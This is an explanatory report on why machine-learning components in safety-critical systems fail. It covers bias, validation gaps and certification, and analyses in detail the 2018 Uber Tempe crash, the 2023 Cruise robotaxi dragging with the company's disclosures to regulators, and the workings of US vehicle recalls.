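# Failures of AI in safety-critical systems: bias, insufficient validation, and whether certification could have prevented them

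## Safety-critical AI, bias, validation and certification

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Examples include aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes and ventilators. More recently, engineers have added components that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These components help to drive cars, raise alarms on hospital wards and read medical scans. Some have injured people, broken safety rules or worked worse for some groups than for others, in ways their developers had not foreseen or had not tested for. Regulators and standards bodies run certification schemes for such systems, but it is an open question how many of the known failures those schemes would have prevented.

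In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system logged no fault. The board named the distracted human operator as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as one of the contributing factors.

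Calling the omission a bias is an inference from those facts, not one of the investigators' findings, but the word fits because the designers had left out a type of situation and the software systematically went wrong in it. Anyone who tested the software only against its design would have had no reason to test that situation. The same omission can therefore cause both bias and a gap in validation.

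### The basic terms

Bias here means systematic error that affects one group of people or one type of situation more than others. For example, an AI system that reads medical scans might miss the same disease more often in women than in men, or a self-driving car might predict pedestrians' paths well at crosswalks and badly elsewhere. Bias between situations can also lead to bias between groups of people. If some neighbourhoods have few crosswalks, the car will mispredict the paths of people who live there more often.

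Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, for instance that a car brakes as hard as the specification demands. Validation checks that the system, as specified and built, does what is needed in the conditions where it will be used, for instance that this braking is enough on real streets at night. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the difference as building the system correctly versus building the right system. The Tempe car withheld emergency braking in the last second before the crash because it was designed to, so it would have passed verification on that point.

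Experience in aviation suggests that validation, which checks that the safety requirements cover every hazard, is harder than verification, which checks that the software meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long careers in assuring critical software, and by their account no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace all the assurance failures behind such accidents to validation or to the descriptions of the environment and hazards that it relies on. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, the software met its requirements, but those requirements had not dealt with the possibility that a flight-control function could act on a single faulty sensor.

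External validation measures a model's performance on people, places or times not used to build it. For example, a model trained to read scans at a university hospital could be tested on patients at a rural hospital. The National Academies cite a very similar case as a frequent source of problems, because the second hospital sees a different mix of patients, and conditions that were rare in the training data may be common there.

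An operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, traffic) in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as dry freeways in daylight. Staying inside the domain does not guarantee safety. Uber restricted its Tempe tests to mapped routes, a top speed of 45 mph and weather without heavy rain or snow, and the crash happened within all of those limits. A domain defined by roads and weather can fail to account for how people behave on the roads.

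Engineers call a hazard a functional insufficiency when nothing is broken but the design cannot handle the situation. The international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) divides the causes into insufficient specification and insufficient performance. On performance, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a light detector that has lost sensitivity as a malfunction, but airborne particles that scatter a healthy sensor's beam as exposing a limit of the design. On specification, *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) considers a remotely driven car that brakes suddenly whenever it loses its connection. The car behind may hit it even though the brakes work perfectly. The missing provision for jaywalkers in Tempe also looks like insufficient specification, though that label is again an inference.

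### Why learned behaviour is hard to specify

In conventional safety engineering, engineers describe the environment, specify what the system must do there, identify hazards, and set safety requirements that remove or reduce them. They then specify how the system will work and verify the result. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this verification relies largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, which is rarely possible for learned behaviour. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, find the same difficulty in regulation, since certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before a system goes into operation.

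A learned component has no written specification of, for example, what a pedestrian looks like. Developers collect images, people label them, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The training examples therefore serve as the specification, and as the National Academies observe, it will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two known inputs should get a response between their two responses. Neural networks are not guaranteed to behave that way. The finished network does not always satisfy even the incomplete specification, since training rarely reduces the error on the training examples to zero.

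Training examples can also specify something nobody intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. It would have scored well on any test set with the same link between bears and snow, but that score would not have shown that it could tell the animals apart.

Then there is the arithmetic of averages. Standard training minimises the average error over all the examples. If situation *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the data and the model errs in it at a rate *e*ᵢ, the quantity that training pushes down is

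E = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …

The National Academies describe in general terms how training can neglect rare cases and how error jumps when those cases become common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 99% of the pedestrians in a data set are at crosswalks and 1% are elsewhere. A model that errs on 1% of the first group and 50% of the second has an average error of about 1.5%, while a model that errs on 2% of both has an average error of 2%. Training to minimize average error would select the first model, even though it fails on half the people away from crosswalks. In a city where 10% of pedestrians cross elsewhere, the same model's average error would rise to 5.9%. The National Academies suggest setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, but this works only for scenarios that someone has thought to list.

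AI error rates are far higher than those safety engineers are used to. The National Academies describe 5% error as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the most critical conventional subsystems have failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, because one misread image is not in itself an accident and a car captures many images of the same object. Still, better training alone cannot close a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in the system's perception.

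An AI system's performance also depends on how closely its operating conditions resemble its training data. The National Academies recount that a drone controller trained by trial and error beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew the learned controllers after the organisers altered the track slightly. Engineers can map and model a racetrack fully, but streets and hospitals are open worlds, where new vehicles, obstacles and diseases keep appearing. Developers can add a detector that flags anything unfamiliar, but a network learns only the features it needed to separate the training examples, so the detector may miss an object that is new in some other respect. To estimate how often the detector will fail, engineers must assume that future novelties will resemble the ones they know about, an assumption they cannot test before deployment.

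Like machine-learning systems, ordinary software has never had complete specifications. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose is knowledge nobody writes down, such as a domain expert's habits or an expectation the client did not think to mention. She also notes that developers validate data less often than code. In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines by sending out a flawed configuration file, months after validating the program that read it. Validation problems therefore predate machine learning. Machine learning also makes verification difficult, which aviation had more or less under control, because engineers cannot review a billion numerical parameters line by line as they can source code.

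The usual remedy is to add a guard, a small conventional program that engineers can verify, which checks each action the learned component proposes and overrides the unsafe ones. This works when a few simple measurements show whether the system is safe, as temperature and pressure do for a nuclear reactor. It works less well when the guard must locate pedestrians, because that is the task that required machine learning. Rueß and Burton accept guards and restricted functions for a small class of systems but doubt that they will work for highly autonomous ones.

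### Who decides, and on what basis

Certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or an independent body, that a system meets stated requirements. Under self-certification, the long-standing American practice for cars, the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and nobody approves it before sale. Under regulatory approval, a public authority must approve the product before it is sold. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules of this kind for automated driving on June 24, 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185. Independent assessment means that people outside the development team, and preferably outside the company, examine the product or the way the company works. They may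 advise a regulator, or they may have no power to stop a sale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A manufacturer can write one for its own files, an assessor can challenge it, and a regulator can make approval depend on it.

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts of the new UN rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A pass/fail test gives a clear answer, but only about the situations it includes. A safety case can address situations that no test contains, but its value depends on whether the reader notices what the argument has left out, and an omission like the one at Tempe is easy to miss on paper.

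Certifiers also must decide what to certify. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards lie in the environment where the software acts. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a lesson for AI. Certifying a model without considering the particular hospital or road where it will be used would provide little evidence of safety.

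### What each kind of evidence can show

An accident investigation explains one event, often in fine detail. The NTSB tracked the Tempe car's changing classifications of the pedestrian down to tenths of a second. The agency establishes facts and a probable cause but does not assign blame or liability. Investigators also cannot determine from one crash how often such cars crash per mile, or whether human drivers do worse on the same road.

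A recall is a formal correction or removal of a defective product. For software, this may be a remote update. Recall records cover many events and can show a pattern, such as a defect returning after a repair. But a defect enters the records only after somebody has noticed it, reported it and persuaded a company or regulator to act, so a product with few recalls may be safe or may have had little scrutiny.

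The evidence on AI in hospitals is mostly about accuracy. An external validation can measure the share of sick patients a model misses at a new hospital, and it gives a far better estimate of that rate than the developer's own test. It does not always show what happened to those patients. A doctor may have spotted the illness without help, or may have been reassured because the model raised no alert. Audits for unequal error have a similar gap. They can show that a pedestrian detector misses children more often than adults in a set of photographs, but linking that difference to an injured child requires further evidence about speeds, distances and whatever else in the car might have caught the mistake.

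Device registries, the public lists of products that a regulator has allowed onto the market, make it possible to compare hundreds of devices. If devices without published validation have more recalls, that association alone doesn't establish the cause. Skipping validation may have caused the recalls, or companies in a hurry may both skip validation and make worse products.

Without studying any failures, statisticians can calculate a limit on what any test programme could prove, for example how many miles a fleet must drive without a death before the record supports a claim about its death rate. The limit applies to every system that meets the calculation's assumptions, but it cannot be used to identify any car or device that has failed.

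## Accident investigations: the Uber and Cruise crashes

### Tempe, March 2018

The car that killed the pedestrian in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. Shortly before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, it was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting. The pedestrian had set out from a wide median, pushing her bicycle. Four signs on the median directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet away, but the NTSB also noted an X-shaped brick pattern there that looked like a footpath.

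Uber's recordings show how the software classified the pedestrian from moment to moment. Radar detected her first, then lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
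| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car hit her at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly by then, mainly for a right turn at the next junction.

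Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of that type of object in that location. For example, it gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane. It gave unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their measured speed, and only if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians.

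Uber's system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known speed, even though she was walking steadily.

Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough to correct the software's prediction. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had some history. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane, as bicycles in traffic lanes usually do. The log therefore suggests that assuming the wrong goal contributed as much to the error as losing the history, though the board did not make this finding. After the crash, Uber changed how the software handled both.

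The software planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Three tenths of a second later, it predicted that the object would be fully in the car's path. There was no longer room to steer around it, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When an emergency arose, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, but the car gave the operator no alert. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber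 told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently.

Under these rules, the car would brake hard in very few real emergencies. The pause began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and a second later the car would usually be closer to the obstacle. It could brake hard only if the obstacle had moved away by then or the first assessment had been wrong. In all other cases the operator had to deal with the emergency, and in Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

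### Could the car have stopped?

At first detection the car was doing 44.3 mph, or 19.8 m/s. If braking builds up at 5 m/s³, it takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s of speed and covers

19.8 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 ≈ 25.4 m.

From the remaining 14.9 m/s, stopping at a constant 7 m/s² takes another

14.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 15.9 m.

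The total is about 41 m, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. Uber's software could therefore have stopped the car within its own limits if it had started braking at least about 2.1 seconds before impact.

The Uber car had far more room than that when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. At 19.8 m/s, it would have travelled 111 m in that time. The NTSB puts the distance at about 350 feet (107 m), and the car's later slowing accounts for part of the difference. By the time the software registered an emergency, only about 23 m were left.

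That was too little to stop within Uber's braking limits, but the Volvo itself could brake harder. In police tests on that road, it decelerated at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would stop it from 43.2 mph in roughly 21 m. That left a thin margin. If the brakes had been delayed by a fifth of a second, the car would still have hit her, but at less than 15 mph.

By the same arithmetic, removing only the one-second pause would have done much less. Braking would still have built up at 5 m/s³, and the car would have struck her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the car would have struck her at about 23 mph, assuming the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s².

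All these figures are for a level road and leave out computer and brake response times. They are also based on a stationary pedestrian, but she was walking out of the car's path, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping. The largest omission is whether the software had a reason to brake. At 107 m she was an object outside the car's lane, where the left-turn lanes begin, and a car that brakes for every such object would be unusable. The calculation shows that a system that correctly predicted her path would have had enough time to brake.

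An attentive person would probably have had enough time as well. The NTSB allowed for the car's coming out of a curve, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, and still concluded that the operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. (The NTSB report also contains a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is the time the car needs to brake to a standstill at 0.92 g. It matches the figure above by coincidence.)

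### The missing safeguards

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 versions that varied the pedestrian's speed and angle. In 17 of them, the car's braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at roughly 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function to work. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a closed track with a standard XC90 and a moving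 dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, so the conflict between the two systems was not hard to solve.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

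Uber had good reason to expect lapses of this kind. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018 by checking a limited amount of video from cameras inside its cars. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and that their performance declines as the machine improves. This operator had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

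The board determined that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It attributed three contributing factors to Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate means of dealing with their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The board also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

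The order of that list can mislead, because Uber had made the operator the only safeguard against a hazard it knew about. Naming her first is still reasonable, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death. But Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely, yet the company had not given its software a goal for these pedestrians.

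### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second crash, people outside the automated car made the first mistakes, which complicated the argument about responsibility. Most of the evidence comes from Cruise (2024), a robotaxi firm owned mainly by General Motors, which ran the car. Cruise released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the crash. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on internet law and policy, objected that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

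*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from the two reports and draws the safety lessons that both left outside their scope. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, though he thinks the basic facts are accurate enough to learn from.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her. The Nissan's driver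 fled.

The Cruise robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. During the 2.6 seconds that she was in its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, which he reads as applying even on a green light.

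About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked predictions only for conflicts with the robotaxi's planned route, so it did not consider that two other road users might hit each other, or where one of them might land. The Nissan and the pedestrian collided 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi's camera captured that first collision, but the robotaxi kept its speed for about a second and then gently accelerated.

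After that collision, the software tracked the pedestrian only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It braked for "occupied space" ahead, meaning an object it could not identify. The brake command came 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. She landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her, and drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect.

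A computer can react faster, and according to the same analysis in Cruise's filing, the car could have avoided all contact by braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, exactly when she landed. Koopman emphasises that it was therefore physically possible for the car to stop in time, but only with an instant reaction. In a shorter article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) grants that some delay may be unavoidable in practice, but says that even a slightly quicker response would probably have reduced her injuries.

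The robotaxi had a better chance to avoid her earlier, when the Nissan hit her. Exponent's summary says that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's timeline, in which the first collision happened about two seconds before the last chance to brake. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph and was more than 20 m from where it later struck her. Once its brakes took hold, it could have stopped in about 7 m, even at its average deceleration after the impact, 0.44 g. The redacted pages may contain an explanation, but the published figures favour Koopman's view that braking for the collision in the next lane would have kept the robotaxi from hitting her.

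In internal discussions, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical." Software could hardly predict where a person thrown over a car will land, but Koopman argues that it did not need to, because a car can slow down whenever a crash is likely beside it, which leaves more time to react to whatever follows.

### The pullover

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

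Exponent attributed this second movement to an error in locating the impact. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the car had been hit, which it determined from object tracking just before contact. By then the front of the car hid most of the pedestrian from the relevant lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place.

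The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane. A labelling error in its map misplaced that lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position and kept driving.

The error that mattered was in the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position, not in its classification of her. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so better recognition of people would not have changed the choice of manoeuvre. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable classification as a cause of the dragging. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

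The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman attributes the mismatch to the pedestrian's legs and notes that the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

### When stopping safely is not safe

Such a manoeuvre aims to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. A car that has lost a sensor, for instance, might pull out of traffic and park. The term comes from a standard vocabulary for driving automation, which defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that this definition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. It also doesn't cover the risk of getting there.

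In San Francisco, the Cruise car caused harm by pulling over after the crash. Pulling over is sensible when the only problem is with the car itself. After a crash, people may be on the ground, the sensors may be damaged or blocked, and data from even a second earlier may be out of date. The software needs accurate information about the scene to choose between pulling over and staying still, but this is when its information is least reliable.

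City emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work, and Koopman thinks Cruise may have programmed an immediate pullover in response. The redacted report does not confirm this; it says only that Cruise wanted the car to be able to leave active traffic.

After a crash, he would require the car to locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before moving. If it couldn't, he would have it wait for a human. Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona, and one of them connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had begun to drag the pedestrian. A short wait would have given the assistant a chance to intervene.

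A car that waits can block an ambulance or be hit from behind, as in the earlier example of the remotely driven car. But when a car has just hit a person, waiting still seems clearly safer, because other drivers can usually see a stopped car and go around it, while a person underneath has no protection if it moves. Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

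### The argument about blame

Cruise's leaders maintained that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident. In their report, the police judged that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Quinn Emanuel agreed that the accident would not have happened "but for" the hit-and-run driver, but added that this was only part of the story.

Koopman replies that the Nissan's driver had no part in the dragging. The Nissan had stopped by then, and the robotaxi made the second movement by itself. He argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, and that a company putting automated cars on public roads has to plan for them. It has to plan for rare events too, because serious accidents are rare but still account for much of the danger on the roads.

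His reply is strongest on the dragging. Cruise has a better case on the first impact, because the pedestrian walked against the signal, the Nissan's driver failed to brake, and a typical human in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit her after she landed. The company can fairly say that others created the emergency. However, the "but for" test only identifies conditions without which an accident would not have happened, and there are usually several. Here they include the robotaxi's acceleration, its failure to react to the collision next to it, and its pullover maneuver. In Tempe, the distracted operator and Uber's design choices were both necessary conditions of the death.

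### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 a.m. the next day, a Cruise engineering director posted in an internal channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it, and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials began. According to its filing, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions.

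Poor internet connections interrupted, or may have interrupted, the video in Cruise's meetings with the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Nobody in those meetings asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. That afternoon the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Journalists saw a shorter version that ended before the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one and ten days after the crash, also left it out.

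On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation in California with immediate effect. The DMV said that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Cruise then paused its driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to deceive regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and shown it to city agencies, which a company trying to hide the footage would be unlikely to do. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting press reports that had left out the Nissan.

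Quinn Emanuel's finding has limits, some of which the firm acknowledged. The firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. Some evidence also suggested that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions in Cruise's first report to NHTSA largely to a paralegal working with little oversight. But Koopman points out that messages quoted elsewhere in the firm's own report show that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had approved a draft that left out the dragging. This does not prove a plan to deceive, but it does show that the omission involved several people and that nobody corrected it for weeks.

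The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, also accused Cruise of failing to share video of the crash. One of its analysts said in a sworn declaration that a Cruise manager had phoned the day after the crash and neither shown nor offered any video. Cruise said the manager had offered it, and Quinn Emanuel found internal messages that supported this account. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine in the dispute and had offered to pay $75,000. It also reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations.

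After the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. According to press reports cited by Koopman, the pedestrian was to receive a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

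Fortune (2024) later reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team had seen. According to notes from an internal review, a remote assistant said that the pedestrian had been "flung onto hood of AV" and that the bumps were audible. Koopman accepts this account, but Exponent's account is that she landed face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her. The assistant may have confused the two cars, since the pedestrian did land on the Nissan's hood. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two remote-team witnesses only after the layoffs, when one declined an interview and the other did not respond.

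### What the two crashes have in common

Neither crash was traced to a component failure. Uber's log recorded no faults, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect in the Volvo. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, but this finding depends on a narrow definition of "fault", because the mislabelled lane edge was plainly an error in the map data. Koopman classes the San Francisco failures as functional insufficiencies, the label suggested earlier for the Tempe crash.

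The designs also failed in a similar way. Both systems detected a person and then lost information they needed about her. Uber's system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Cruise's lost track of a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away, and nothing in its design accounted for the possibility that she was still nearby. A human driver who sees someone disappear behind a parked van expects them to still be there. Neither design had a reliable equivalent of that expectation, and better sensors alone would not have provided one.

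Both companies had also removed a person who might have compensated for the system's failure. Uber had removed the second operator, and Cruise, with the state's permission, had removed the safety driver. Koopman argues that someone in the driver's seat would probably have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash is a reason for caution, because Uber's remaining operator was not watching the road. But noticing a pedestrian in time takes constant attention, whereas even an inattentive driver would probably have felt the Cruise car run over something and stopped it from moving again.

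### How far the findings reach

When investigators trace a crash to the design of a car's driving software, they have found a hazard in every car that runs it, whether or not the others have met the situation that exposes it. Every Volvo XC90 in Uber's test fleet ran the same system as the car that crashed, and Cruise's recall covered 950 units. Investigating a crash caused by a human driver usually reveals little about other drivers.

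That reasoning applies only within a single company's fleet. Other companies predict paths and respond to collisions in their own ways, and both Uber and Cruise changed their software after the crashes. Engineers elsewhere can use the crashes to identify specific things to check, such as whether the software keeps an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, or what the car does after hitting something it cannot identify, but they cannot tell from the crashes how many other systems share the flaws.

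The two crashes are also not a representative sample. Investigators studied them at length because one killed a woman and the other severely injured one, and because Cruise's silence turned its crash into a scandal. Both involved pedestrians crossing at night against the rules, but two cases are too few to show whether this reflects a general weakness or a coincidence.

Extensive driving before each crash did not reveal the flaws involved. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and Cruise counted more than five million miles of driving before its first pedestrian injury. A flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances can remain in the software through any number of ordinary trips. A later section discusses how much safety such a record can prove.

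The companies' evidence that their fixes work needs similar caution. Uber reran the Tempe crash in simulation with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Cruise told NHTSA that its update would have kept the robotaxi stationary after it hit the woman. Both claims are plausible, but each comes from the manufacturer and concerns a single event its engineers had already studied in detail. Both crashes began with situations the engineers had not anticipated, and neither test included a new situation of that kind.

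## Recall records: Tesla driver assistance and Waymo robotaxis

Uber and Cruise each tested a repair only against the crash that had prompted it. Recall records can show what happens after a repair, because the repaired cars stay on the road and the regulator keeps collecting reports about them. Tesla and Waymo both have long recall records, and similar failures kept appearing in both after the company announced a fix.

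### How an American defect case works

US carmakers certify their own products, so most of NHTSA's work on driving software starts once the cars are on the road. Its Office of Defects Investigation looks for patterns in owners' complaints, manufacturers' reports and the crash reports that companies must file if automation was running shortly before the impact. Anyone can petition the office. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools, with links to three videos as evidence. The claim is still only an allegation, and the office opened a case on October 9, 2026 to decide whether to grant the petition.

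NHTSA investigators look for defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety. They usually begin with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious, they upgrade it to an engineering analysis, with more testing and more data from the manufacturer. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers nearly always start one themselves, sometimes to settle an open investigation. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days.

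After that, the manufacturer must describe the remedy and file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The manufacturer also must not sell a vehicle with the defect until it is repaired, according to another NHTSA letter. If the agency doubts that the repair works, it can open a recall query.

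These rules were written for private owners and dealers, and they fit Waymo poorly. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it has no owners to notify and a ban on sales affects it little. A company that owns its fleet can also update every vehicle over the air before it files anything, so its recalls are often public records of repairs it has already made. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed in May 2025, covers 1,212 robotaxis with software released before November 7, 2024.

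Unlike an accident investigation, a defect investigation can gather every report about cars that share a design, and the agency can examine the cars again after the repair. These records can show that a failure recurs, but they rarely include how often the cars handled the same situation correctly, so they usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The manufacturer writes the recall filing, so it has a large say in whether failures count as one defect or several.

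### Three fatal crashes with Autopilot

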